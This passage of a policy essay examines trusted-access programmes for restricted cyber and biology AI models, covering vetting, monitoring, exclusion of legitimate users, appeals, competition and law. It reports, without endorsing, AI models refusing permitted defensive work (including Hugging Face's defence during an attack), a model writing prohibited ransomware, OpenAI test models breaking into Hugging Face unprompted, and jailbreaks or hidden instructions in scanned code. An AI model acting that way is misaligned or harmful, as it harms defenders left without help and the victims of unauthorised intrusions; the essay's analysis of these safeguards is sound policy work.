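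Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It is not known to have published the outcome, so the report remains unconfirmed. If the report is right, the group never applied for access, so no reviewer misjudged an application. The technology news site TNW attributed the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor that held credentials.

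David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak had been "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

Thieves can also take over an approved account. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole companies' API keys for AI services from those companies' software vendors. Anthropic found that an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity service. The key gave access to ordinary Claude models, not Mythos. Anthropic limits vetted customers' keys to seven days, and under that limit the stolen key would have expired at least two weeks earlier.

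Some customers may sell their access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its officials as saying that attackers combine software written for red teams with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". So a black market in access to hosted models exists, but it is unclear whether anyone has sold access from a vetted account.

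Many attackers don't need a vetted account. A CrowdStrike analyst told a conference that even older open models work well for attackers, because their safeguards are easy to overcome. He said that in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes after very basic instructions. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency considered none of the weaknesses new. Vetting can therefore prevent only the harm that requires a better model than attackers can already download.

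A customer with access can also distill the model, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models lack the necessary safeguards. If someone copied dangerous abilities this way, closing the account would not remove the copy. The threat report includes one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and no other misuse of either.

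That is mildly reassuring about vetting, but the report covers only activity that Anthropic detected. It also ends in August, before the new Cyber Verification Program began, so it can't show how well that programme keeps attackers out.

### What monitoring and user limits can catch

A provider can correct a bad approval by monitoring what the customer does. This is why Anthropic keeps Fable usage data for 30 days. The company acknowledges that the policy causes real problems with customers but says it needs the data to study and stop jailbreaks. Many customers have good reason to object. A hospital's security logs, for example, can contain patient data and a list of the hospital's unfixed weaknesses.

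Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should be acceptable to more customers because the system monitors automatically with zero data retention, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). But if the automatic system misses something, Anthropic's investigators may have less to examine.

Monitoring has the same base-rate problem as vetting. If the looser check admits about 9,500 honest customers and one attacker, and monitoring wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers each month, staff have to look through about 95 innocent cases a month to find the attacker. They also have to tell an authorised attack from a crime, and both can involve the same commands. The provider may see which network the customer is attacking without knowing whether the network's owner agreed. A ransom note or a sudden series of unrelated targets is a clearer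 sign of crime.

Attackers can also work faster than reviewers. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the flag the next morning is too late to protect that victim, but can still protect later ones. Reviewers may have more time to stop a biological attack, because growing a pathogen takes much longer than copying a database. But the attacker needs the model only for the instructions, and will still have them after the account is cancelled.

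User limits reduce the number of people who could misuse an approved account or lose control of one. Red Team Access allows each customer at most 75 users, but 200 customers could still have 15,000 users in total. If one user in 10,000 turned dishonest each year, there would be an average of 1.5 cases a year. With Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so a small company's accountant gets the same access as its security staff. That may be tolerable because Defense Access blocks most attacks, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege.

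### Giving customers the patch instead of the model

A provider can avoid some of these judgements by giving customers only finished work, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. For each flaw the tool finds, the customer receives a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch. A customer who wants to work on the fix interactively has to use models it can already access, so the scan doesn't give it interactive access to Mythos.

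This makes the customer's intent less important, because a dishonest customer can do less harm with a list of patches than with a model that writes attacks on request. It also leaves Anthropic fewer organisations to vet, since the buyers of a product built on Mythos don't need approval.

A finished output can still help an attacker, though. A patch shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains vulnerable. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws. Claude Security's findings could be even more useful to such criminals, because they describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but much widely used code is public. An attacker could submit that code, collect the findings and ask an unrestricted open model to write the exploits. The provider therefore still has to check whose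 code it is scanning.

The customer also supplies the code that Mythos reads, and could hide instructions in it. Anthropic and its partners have measures to keep the model on its assigned task. Like classifiers, these measures have to withstand deliberate manipulation.

Output-only access suits customers who want something repaired, but not a penetration tester, whose job is to carry out the attack, or the vaccine laboratory, which needs the instructions for growing the virus. The laboratory could perhaps hire an approved contractor to grow the virus and deliver an inactivated vaccine, but it would then depend on the contractor for work it is qualified to do itself. This arrangement would resemble the managed services that Anthropic allows in cybersecurity.

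### What modules would change

With separate modules, approving the wrong customer would expose only one domain. Today, a dishonest security firm with access to Mythos still faces the biology safeguards, but it can try to jailbreak them. If the virology module were off, a jailbreak would help the firm much less.

The provider could then be fairly lenient in one domain without loosening its checks in another. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants want cybersecurity and 500 want virology. If the provider uses the looser check for cybersecurity and the stricter one for virology, it refuses about 575 legitimate applicants instead of 2,000. Providers can already do this with separate programmes, but being lenient is safer when a customer admitted for cybersecurity can't access the virology capabilities.

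Granting access to each module separately would help most against thieves and dishonest employees, who have to take whatever access they find. Someone who stole a security firm's account, for example, would not get the virology module. Separate access would help least against attackers who apply for it themselves, because they will ask for the module they want.

Once the provider turns on the virology module for a customer, ablation no longer protects against that customer's misuse of virology, and an impostor gets the same knowledge as an honest vaccine laboratory. The only remaining safeguards are refusal training, classifiers and monitoring, as for Mythos customers today. A developer that dropped its classifiers because it had modules would make each wrong approval more dangerous than it is now. It would do better to keep the classifiers on for approved customers and block, for example,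 questions about making a virus more transmissible, which few vaccine laboratories need to ask.

The provider can turn the module off again as soon as it discovers the mistake. The impostor keeps every answer received before then.

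## Who is shut out, and at what cost?

Checks strict enough to stop impostors also stop some of the people the programmes exist to serve. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants for a virology module, even the looser check refused about 500 honest ones. Legitimate users can lose out in three ways: the rules make them ineligible, a reviewer wrongly refuses them, or the provider admits them and later cuts them off. These problems need different remedies, because reviewing applications more carefully doesn't help a virologist who has no programme to apply to or a customer who loses access months after being admitted.

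No provider is known to sell removable modules, so all the known cases of people being shut out come from programmes that relax safeguards. A provider with modules would still need rules on who may use them, and those rules would probably exclude much the same people.

### Ineligible from the start

Anthropic and OpenAI both close their penetration-testing tiers to independent researchers. A young firm also fails Anthropic's evidence rules if it has no accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, however good its testers are. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, if they have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. But OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, according to its troubleshooting guide, so a researcher who meets both requirements may still be shut out.

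Biology is the clearest case of a whole profession missing out. Professional biologists, however good their records, had almost no way to get help from Fable, the stronger model, from its launch on 9 June 2026 until at least 27 August, when Anthropic was still limiting them to its Opus models.

In effect, biologists had to rely on Opus so that everyone else could get Fable weeks or months earlier. The difference between the two models could matter a great deal in biology, since Anthropic reported that Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

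OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is more restrictive, admitting only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A three-person start-up without such an agreement is ineligible, even if its biosafety is excellent. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Access also depends on location and contacts. Anthropic wouldn't name the countries of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June. The Australian trade publication IDM relayed a Financial Times list of 14, which included Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and several countries in Western Europe, but none in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, but it suggests that most of the early places went to rich countries on good terms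 with the United States. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* named Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the newcomers.

Axios reported that organisations had spent two months before that expansion lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large companies employ people to do this kind of lobbying, but a rural hospital doesn't.

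Ukraine got into OpenAI's programme through diplomacy. In September, its consul general in San Francisco and OpenAI's head of national security policy announced the arrangement on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Ukraine has a strong claim, because its incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI. Other governments can apply through OpenAI's form, but it is unclear whether a less prominent country would get the same attention.

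Because the US government takes part in the reviews for Anthropic's top tier, a Brazilian team that wants to test Brazil's power grid has to describe its work to a foreign state.

### Wrongly refused

Outsiders can rarely confirm that a refusal was wrong. The provider holds the records and often gives no reason, so most of the public evidence is individual complaints.

A user posted an unverified complaint on OpenAI's community forum under the title *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The user claims to be a security researcher at a very large company who applied as an individual, for personal research. Persona, the identity-checking service, accepted the user's documents, but OpenAI's system displayed a message that the identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible. Four or five more attempts produced the same message. The user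 suspected a bug triggered by an earlier application through the form for organisations.

OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither override the result nor explain it, and that the programme had no retries or appeals. They later moved the discussion to a private support ticket. According to the writer, Anthropic had approved the same person instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague from the same team. If this is accurate, a researcher whom Anthropic had approved couldn't find out why OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI's decision may still have been correct, because the researcher's OpenAI account may have had some other problem that the writer didn't mention or know about. OpenAI's current guide allows another attempt if the form offers one, but support staff still can't change or explain a decision.

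People can also run into a wrongful block before they apply for anything. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a harmless question about configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question as a cyber violation. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and got in within a few days. He then found an error in the other direction, because Claude Opus 4.7 would write ransomware for him, which Anthropic prohibits for everyone, including approved users. This is one person's account from April 2026, before Anthropic introduced the present tiers.

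Such complaints seem common. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns even its approved customers that the safeguards may still block some permitted work.

### Admitted, then cut off

In the best-documented withdrawal of access, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and called the fault "our error", but the users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. Some of them may never have qualified. OpenAI is not known to have published how many accounts lost access.

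Rule changes can also end access. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key. Anyone who later switches off the required account protection can lose approval. Switching it back on doesn't restore approval, so the user has to verify their identity again and go through another review. These rules make approved accounts harder to steal, but a careless researcher can lose access as easily as a dishonest one.

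Governments can also cut customers off. The technology news site DIGIT reported that even Fable, the public model, became unavailable for a time after the US imposed restrictions on foreign nationals in June 2026, and returned when the government reversed its export controls.

### Approved but still waiting

A researcher can be granted access and still be unable to use it, because their university or hospital also has to agree. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls this the authorization gap. The study covers academic access to AI in general, and most of the programmes in it provide subscriptions, credits or computing time. Only one, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, is a trusted-access programme of the kind discussed here.

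Lavinda collected 15 publicly documented pathways on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met criteria fixed in advance. AI developers ran six, universities or university groups ran three, and a public agency ran one. An AI model then classified each pathway's terms twice, using the same rulebook but without seeing its earlier answers.

The programmes were mostly clear about who could apply. Nine of the ten stated at least one condition, and five accepted only certain types of institution. They were much less clear about what happened next:

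| What the public terms left open | Programmes, out of ten |
|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Who is responsible for use and for people added later | 5–7 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
| A clear path from the award to the intended use, with no further step by the institution | 8–9 |

The ranges show where the two passes disagreed. The last row includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear, so researchers did not necessarily hit an obstacle in all eight or nine. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements but found only three.

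The study also describes a single award of 25 seats to a laboratory at an American university. Under university policy, staff had to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda, who led the laboratory, asked whether supervised students could use the seats for work with public data. The request automatically opened a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the study. One case can't show how common such delays are, particularly when the researcher was also the applicant, but it does show that an award the provider counts as a success can produce no research.

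Delay would matter more for a virology module. According to Lavinda's data, Anthropic's life science approvals normally last a year, or about half a year for high-risk work. If the term starts at approval and a university takes three months to clear a high-risk project, about half the access period is gone before the work begins. Universities that already have contracts and review staff will clear such projects faster, so a small college without them can get much less usable time from the same award.

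### What access does to competition

Security companies compete partly on how many flaws they find and how fast, so a better model should help them win clients. But the measured gap between restricted and ordinary models can be small. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws, OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

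For users without approval, refusals probably matter more than the model's raw ability. The public safeguards stopped every attempt in Anthropic's test of long attacks, so a penetration-testing firm without approval would have had to do all that work by hand or with a weaker model.

The right to build the model into a product may be worth even more. Ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't include it, but a separate OpenAI partner programme lets companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks put its cyber models into the products and services they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents this as a way to reach products that "defenders already depend on". This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it favours established sellers, since hardly anyone depends on a start-up's product yet. Anthropic offers start-ups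 a more predictable route, because any approved organisation can submit a defensive product for review and expect an answer in about a week.

Some companies already use their approval in marketing. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software, announced that it had joined Anthropic's programme and gained access to Claude's "full dual-use capabilities". The trade press also covered ArmorCode's acceptance (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). These companies evidently expect customers to care about approval, but their announcements don't establish that anyone switched supplier because of it.

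The providers also sell products in the fields where they control access to their models. OpenAI markets Daybreak as a suite of security products, one of which scans code continuously and prepares patches, and Anthropic sells Claude Security. A company that makes a code scanner may therefore have to ask a competitor for permission to use the best model. It may also have to tell that competitor what its product does and how customers use it, because Anthropic asks for this information when it reviews a product.

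Biology has a similar conflict. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how the company formed its own biology research group in spring 2026 and built a laboratory for it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company was also expanding a drug programme. While this work was under way that summer, Anthropic kept most outside biologists on Opus. A drug company might reasonably wonder whether it will get the strongest model as early as Anthropic's own scientists do.

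Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have refused an applicant for being a competitor, and some evidence suggests that they don't. Anthropic's rival Google was among the first members of Glasswing, and several of OpenAI's partners sell their own security products. A provider also earns money from the customers it admits. But it could favour its own business without refusing anyone, for example by taking two months to review a rival's application.

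Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. It also notes that OpenAI would at first limit its more permissive model to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Any limited release gives those with access a head start, whatever the provider intends.

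Nobody yet knows how much that head start is worth. In June, Axios treated it as an open question whether approved users would build products that others couldn't match. The effects documented since then are lobbying, advertising and partnerships. No known study has measured lost contracts, higher prices or firms going out of business because they lacked access. Harm to competition is plausible given the incentives, but the evidence so far mostly shows how companies behave when they expect an advantage.

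### Depending on a model you can't keep

A customer with hosted access has no copy of the model, so everything they have built on it stops working when the provider withdraws the model or closes their account. A company that buys ordinary software, by contrast, can often keep running an old version after the seller stops supporting it.

In one routine withdrawal, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, having first offered it in May 2026. OpenAI advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. That model may well be better, but a firm that has spent months learning when GPT-5.5-Cyber makes mistakes will have to start testing again. A vaccine laboratory in a similar position would also be unable to repeat an old analysis with the same model if a regulator or another scientist questioned the result.

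Moving to another provider takes time because approval doesn't transfer. A Red Team customer of Anthropic has to apply to OpenAI from scratch, and the forum complaint suggests that the two providers can reach different decisions. Anthropic doesn't even carry approval over between two accounts held by the same company. A cautious customer could get approved by both providers in advance and keep an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, on its own machines as a backup. Large firms can do this more easily than small ones.

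A provider worried about a laboratory's virology work could switch off the virology module for that laboratory and leave the rest of the model running, which would do less damage than closing the account. However, the laboratory might not notice, because the model would still answer its questions, but less well and in ways that are hard to spot. Users of Claude get a notice when a weaker model takes over. The provider would similarly need to tell customers which modules were on and warn them before changing this.

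### What outsiders gain from staged access

Those left out may still benefit when others get a model first. By early June, Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in its members' code, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Millions of people who have never heard of Mythos use that software. OpenAI says its own staff used Daybreak Red to find two unknown flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of V8's protective barriers. An independent researcher whom OpenAI denies access still gets a safer browser once the flaws are fixed.

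OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have a limited time to prepare before attackers use similar capabilities at scale. Giving everyone the model on the same day would waste that time. But a head start helps only if somebody uses it to install fixes, and a list of 10,000 flaws doesn't show how many the members had repaired. The head start also does little for software whose makers weren't invited. That software keeps its flaws, and attackers may turn to it as other targets become better protected.

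Staged access makes less sense in biology. Developers can patch a software flaw within days, but there is no comparable quick fix for a newly designed virus. Vaccine laboratories are among those who would prepare for one, and in the summer of 2026 they were mostly using Opus like everybody else. The restriction may have kept a dangerous tool from attackers, which is a good reason for it, but it gave most of biology's defenders no head start.

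Refused applicants keep the public version, which has become more useful. Anthropic reported in September that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before. That figure and the one for August's cut in biology fallbacks both come from Anthropic itself, and neither change helps much with the professional work that the safeguards block on purpose.

The programmes themselves have grown quickly. About six months after Anthropic handpicked its first partners, any security team could apply for Mythos. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations that didn't let the company retain their data, and some of them can now join. The companies have also put money into reaching people with fewer contacts:

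- OpenAI offered $10 million in credits when it launched its pilot in February, as OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* records. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad.
- Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits that supports open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).
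- Anthropic also committed up to $15 million to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, and California and Texas have already joined, as StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports.

This is fairly strong evidence against the fear that a small group will keep the best models to itself for years. A biologist who lost a summer of work can probably recover. But these sums are what the companies have promised, not what anybody has used, and a small-town water company may need free credits less than it needs an employee who understands the tool.

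Open-weight models are a partial substitute, although they lag behind closed models. A small testing firm can use one on a client's network today without applying to any provider, but it would do worse than an approved competitor on the hardest targets.

### The numbers that would settle the dispute

The providers publish how many organisations they admit and how much money they commit, but neither is known to publish how many applicants it refuses. The most useful figures would be applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals for each tier, broken down by country, size and type of applicant, with the reason for each decision and the time it took. These would show, for instance, whether firms with fewer than ten employees fail on their security controls or on their paperwork. The provider could fix paperwork problems cheaply.

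An approval rate alone could mislead. A programme that approves 95% of applicants may be generous, or its published rules may have discouraged most small firms from applying. Finding out which is true would require a survey of people who never applied. If many refused applicants got in on a second attempt with the same evidence, that would also suggest that the first decisions were arbitrary.

Suppose independent reviewers re-examined 200 refusals and judged 195 of the applicants to be honest. When attackers are rare, even a good check refuses mostly honest people, so this result alone wouldn't show that the check is bad. The reviewers would also need to know how many attackers the check stopped in tests with fake applications, and how often approved accounts misuse the model. If approved customers almost never misuse it, even though the check misses most of the fake attackers, the provider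 is turning away honest people for little benefit.

Measuring the effect on competition requires a different comparison, between similar firms that applied in the same week but got access weeks apart. Such gaps may exist because Anthropic's Red Team reviews are running late. Researchers could count the flaws each firm reported and the contracts it won during the gap. The order in which firms get access may not be random, and a few weeks may be too short to affect contracts, but even a rough result would be better evidence than the press releases available now.

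For academic access, Lavinda proposes that programmes record how many awards are ever used, how long recipients take to start, whether the institution has cleared the project, whether work continues after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and who is responsible for people added to the project. The same records would suit a virology module. A provider that had approved 100 laboratories could then tell whether 90 or only 30 were using the module.

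## To whom does a provider answer for its choices?

Better figures on refusals would show how a provider uses its power to admit and exclude, but some critics object to its having that power at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Access gives a customer a large advantage.
2. The provider profits from deciding who gets it.
3. The provider doesn't publish all of its criteria.
4. No outsider reviews its decisions.
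5. So the provider holds a power for which it answers to nobody.

The argument would apply equally to a company that switched modules on and off, but all the evidence so far comes from programmes that relax safeguards.

Project Glasswing drew this kind of criticism two weeks after its launch. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) objected that Anthropic had turned to a handpicked group, and argued that workers and watchdogs needed to be included. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, welcomes Glasswing as a first step but points out that Anthropic runs the project, which can't bind anyone. The essay also warns that a badly designed successor could become a cartel in which competitors have to beg for licences that established companies would rather withhold.

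### What access is worth

Anthropic itself describes early access as an advantage. It says Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It also expected the window to close. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

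Each new restricted model creates another head start, even if a single one of that length sounds tolerable. OpenAI announced Astra, another restricted model, in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview, so a firm that waits half a year for each generation may never work with the newest model.

An attack in July 2026 shows how much access can matter in an emergency. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being instructed to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused. Two weeks is too long to wait for a verification decision while under attack. The refusal slowed and weakened Hugging Face's defence, but it was able to use an open Chinese model instead.

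### Who profits

OpenAI and Anthropic both make money from these programmes. According to Forlini, OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Axios observed in June that selective access let both companies sell frightening capabilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing.

A provider earns nothing from a refusal, so the profit motive mostly favours admitting applicants, but the risk of blame favours refusing them. If a provider admits an attacker, it may face bad publicity and lawsuits. If it wrongly refuses a four-person testing firm, it loses four subscriptions and hardly anyone hears about it. The revenue from a large bank may justify the risk and the extra hours of review, but refusing the small firm is usually cheaper. Small applicants could therefore do worse even if nobody at the provider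 wants them to.

### How OpenAI chose Astra's first users

OpenAI once presented itself as the alternative to hand-picking users. The Glasswing essay quotes OpenAI's April promise to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". Five months later, OpenAI hand-picked the first users of Astra's strongest cyber functions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) explained that the company was being careful because Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which it calls Critical. A "small group of alpha testers" would get the advanced functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers.

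OpenAI disclosed little about the selection. A spokesperson told Forlini that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them and did not publish how many there were or why it had picked these companies over others in the programme. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch two days later, covers jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring but not the choice of testers.

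The condition for widening access was just as vague. OpenAI said it would expand access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". It accepted that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work in the meantime (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

Three months later, Blue customers still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval, and OpenAI says it is working to change this. The delay may be justified for such a capable model. But because OpenAI never published a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Astra has failed a test or the company has changed its plans.

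### Sole discretion and missing appeals

Anthropic claims sole discretion over withdrawing access. The one limit is that its rules tie a withdrawal to misconduct, but Anthropic alone decides whether the misconduct took place.

OpenAI gives itself more discretion. Its *Подати запит на довірений доступ для кібербезпеки*, the Ukrainian edition of its application form for organisations, includes the participant terms in English. They allow OpenAI to take any action it considers necessary to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business", including suspending a customer without a refund. Read literally, this would let OpenAI suspend a customer that had broken no rule.

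OpenAI's support staff ruled out retries and appeals for failed verifications in a forum reply. OpenAI now lets some people try again, including those whose paid plan lapsed, but its guide still mentions no appeal to a person who could overturn a failure.

In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes being caught between these rules. The user says OpenAI removed their access in July 2026 only because a paid plan had lapsed. OpenAI's email advised contacting Support about any error, and Support replied that it couldn't override the result. The story is unverified, but the reported reply is consistent with OpenAI's published rule.

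Both companies hear appeals from people who lose an ordinary account, and OpenAI has a form for this. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. A person banned from the free chatbot can thus ask Anthropic to reconsider, but for a testing firm refused Red Team Access, Anthropic suggests only a new application. Reapplying helps a firm whose evidence was weak but does little for one whose reviewer misread good evidence.

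### Does the provider answer to nobody?

The claim that no outsider reviews access decisions was more accurate in April than it is now. The US government takes part in every review for Anthropic's top tier. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A provider that takes such orders answers to the government, whether or not the government chooses better than the provider would.

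A provider still doesn't answer to the applicants. No government is known to hear complaints from firms that Anthropic or OpenAI has turned away, and officials who worry about attackers have little reason to ask how many honest firms were refused. The critics' conclusion is too broad, but it holds for rejected applicants, who have the most direct complaint.

### Facebook and the advertising researchers

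Social media companies have long held a similar power over researchers who need their data. In 2020, a team at New York University asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The team had found systematic gaps in Facebook's own public archive of these advertisements. Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to data tools they used for other work.

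Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, in line with an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. His letter did not oblige Facebook to restore the accounts.

Facebook controlled something others needed, stood to lose from what they found, and gave protection as its reason for denying them access. Outsiders could check that reason only because Facebook had attributed it to a regulator, which publicly disagreed. An AI provider that refuses an applicant because of "risk considerations" hasn't named anyone who could contradict that reason.

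The comparison is limited because the researchers in Facebook's case were investigating Facebook itself, whereas most applicants to Anthropic and OpenAI want to defend their own systems. The provider's conflict of interest is therefore usually milder, except when the applicant is a competitor or studies the provider's safety failures.

The more important difference is how much harm can follow when the company admits the wrong person. At Facebook, such a mistake did real damage when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica got data on up to 87 million users through an academic's app, but a wrongly admitted virology customer might help to start an epidemic. Admitting researchers when in doubt would be a sensible policy for Facebook, although in the EU regulators now vet such researchers. The same policy would be reckless for a virology module. The Facebook case is a good argument for making providers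 explain their refusals, but not for making them refuse less often.

### What the providers can say in reply

Providers have a reason to keep some of their criteria secret, because impostors could use a full list to prepare their applications. How much this matters depends on the criterion. Anyone can read that Anthropic accepts a CREST accreditation, and knowing this doesn't make the accreditation easier to get. But a rule that flags applications from a certain kind of email address would stop working the day it was published. So a provider can safely publish the evidence it requires, but should keep its methods for spotting fakes secret. Publishing customers' names is a harder case, because a list of those with the least restricted models would help attackers choose which accounts to steal.

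Providers can also point out that companies may generally choose their customers. A law firm, for example, doesn't have to justify turning down a client. But there are exceptions for services people depend on heavily, such as railways and telephone companies, which have long had to serve everyone on reasonable terms. This exception doesn't fit an AI provider as long as several companies sell comparable models and decide separately. If they all adopted the same checks, or shared their lists of refusals, an applicant rejected by one would have nowhere else to go.

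Providers' best reply is that they now publish much more. In April, Anthropic chose its partners privately. By October it had published three tiers, lists of accepted evidence and target review times, which is a big improvement.

But the early, private selection still has effects. New applicants have to make a case for joining the top tier, while Glasswing's existing members transfer into it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Astra launch came seven months after OpenAI had opened its programme to applications, so published rules did not stop the company from choosing privately when a stronger model arrived. If this becomes the pattern, applicants will get clear rules for each model only after the head start it gives has lost much of its value.

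### What the law makes providers disclose

No law is known to require a provider to explain individual access decisions. Three laws come closest:

| Law | Nearest duty | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a model's intended uses and its generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The public |
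| EU AI Act | Document a model's acceptable-use policies and methods of distribution | Regulators, on request |

The two American laws require these details in a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explain. Because the requirement is limited to what is "generally applicable", a rule that only organisations can have Red Team Access would probably count, but a decision to refuse one organisation would not. Each report must also include a way to contact the developer, which is much less than a right to an answer.

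California also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that relies on vetting for this purpose would presumably have to describe it there. The developer could black out parts of the description to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's law also prohibits false or misleading statements, which might apply to a developer that advertised strict vetting but didn't carry it out.

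The EU AI Act lets regulators see a provider's general policy but gives nothing to people who apply for access. Its right to an explanation covers certain decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI systems, but not decisions about who may use an AI system.

Two older European laws may be more useful. Under the Digital Services Act, Anthropic already reports on how it handles complaints about certain features of Claude.ai, although vetting is not known to be among them. The EU's data protection law gives individuals, but not companies, the right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a person review them. A researcher rejected by an automatic identity check could try to use this right, but would have to show that losing access had a legal or similarly significant effect. No court is known to have ruled on such a case.

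### When a vetted customer does harm

Suppose an employee of an approved testing firm uses a less restricted model to break into a hospital that never hired the firm, and the hospital sues everyone involved. OpenAI's participant terms push the cost towards the customer:

- The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials.
- If OpenAI has to pay a third party because somebody used those credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must reimburse it, including legal fees.
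- The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply, so the bill has no ceiling. Government bodies that can't lawfully accept the reimbursement clause are exempt from it.

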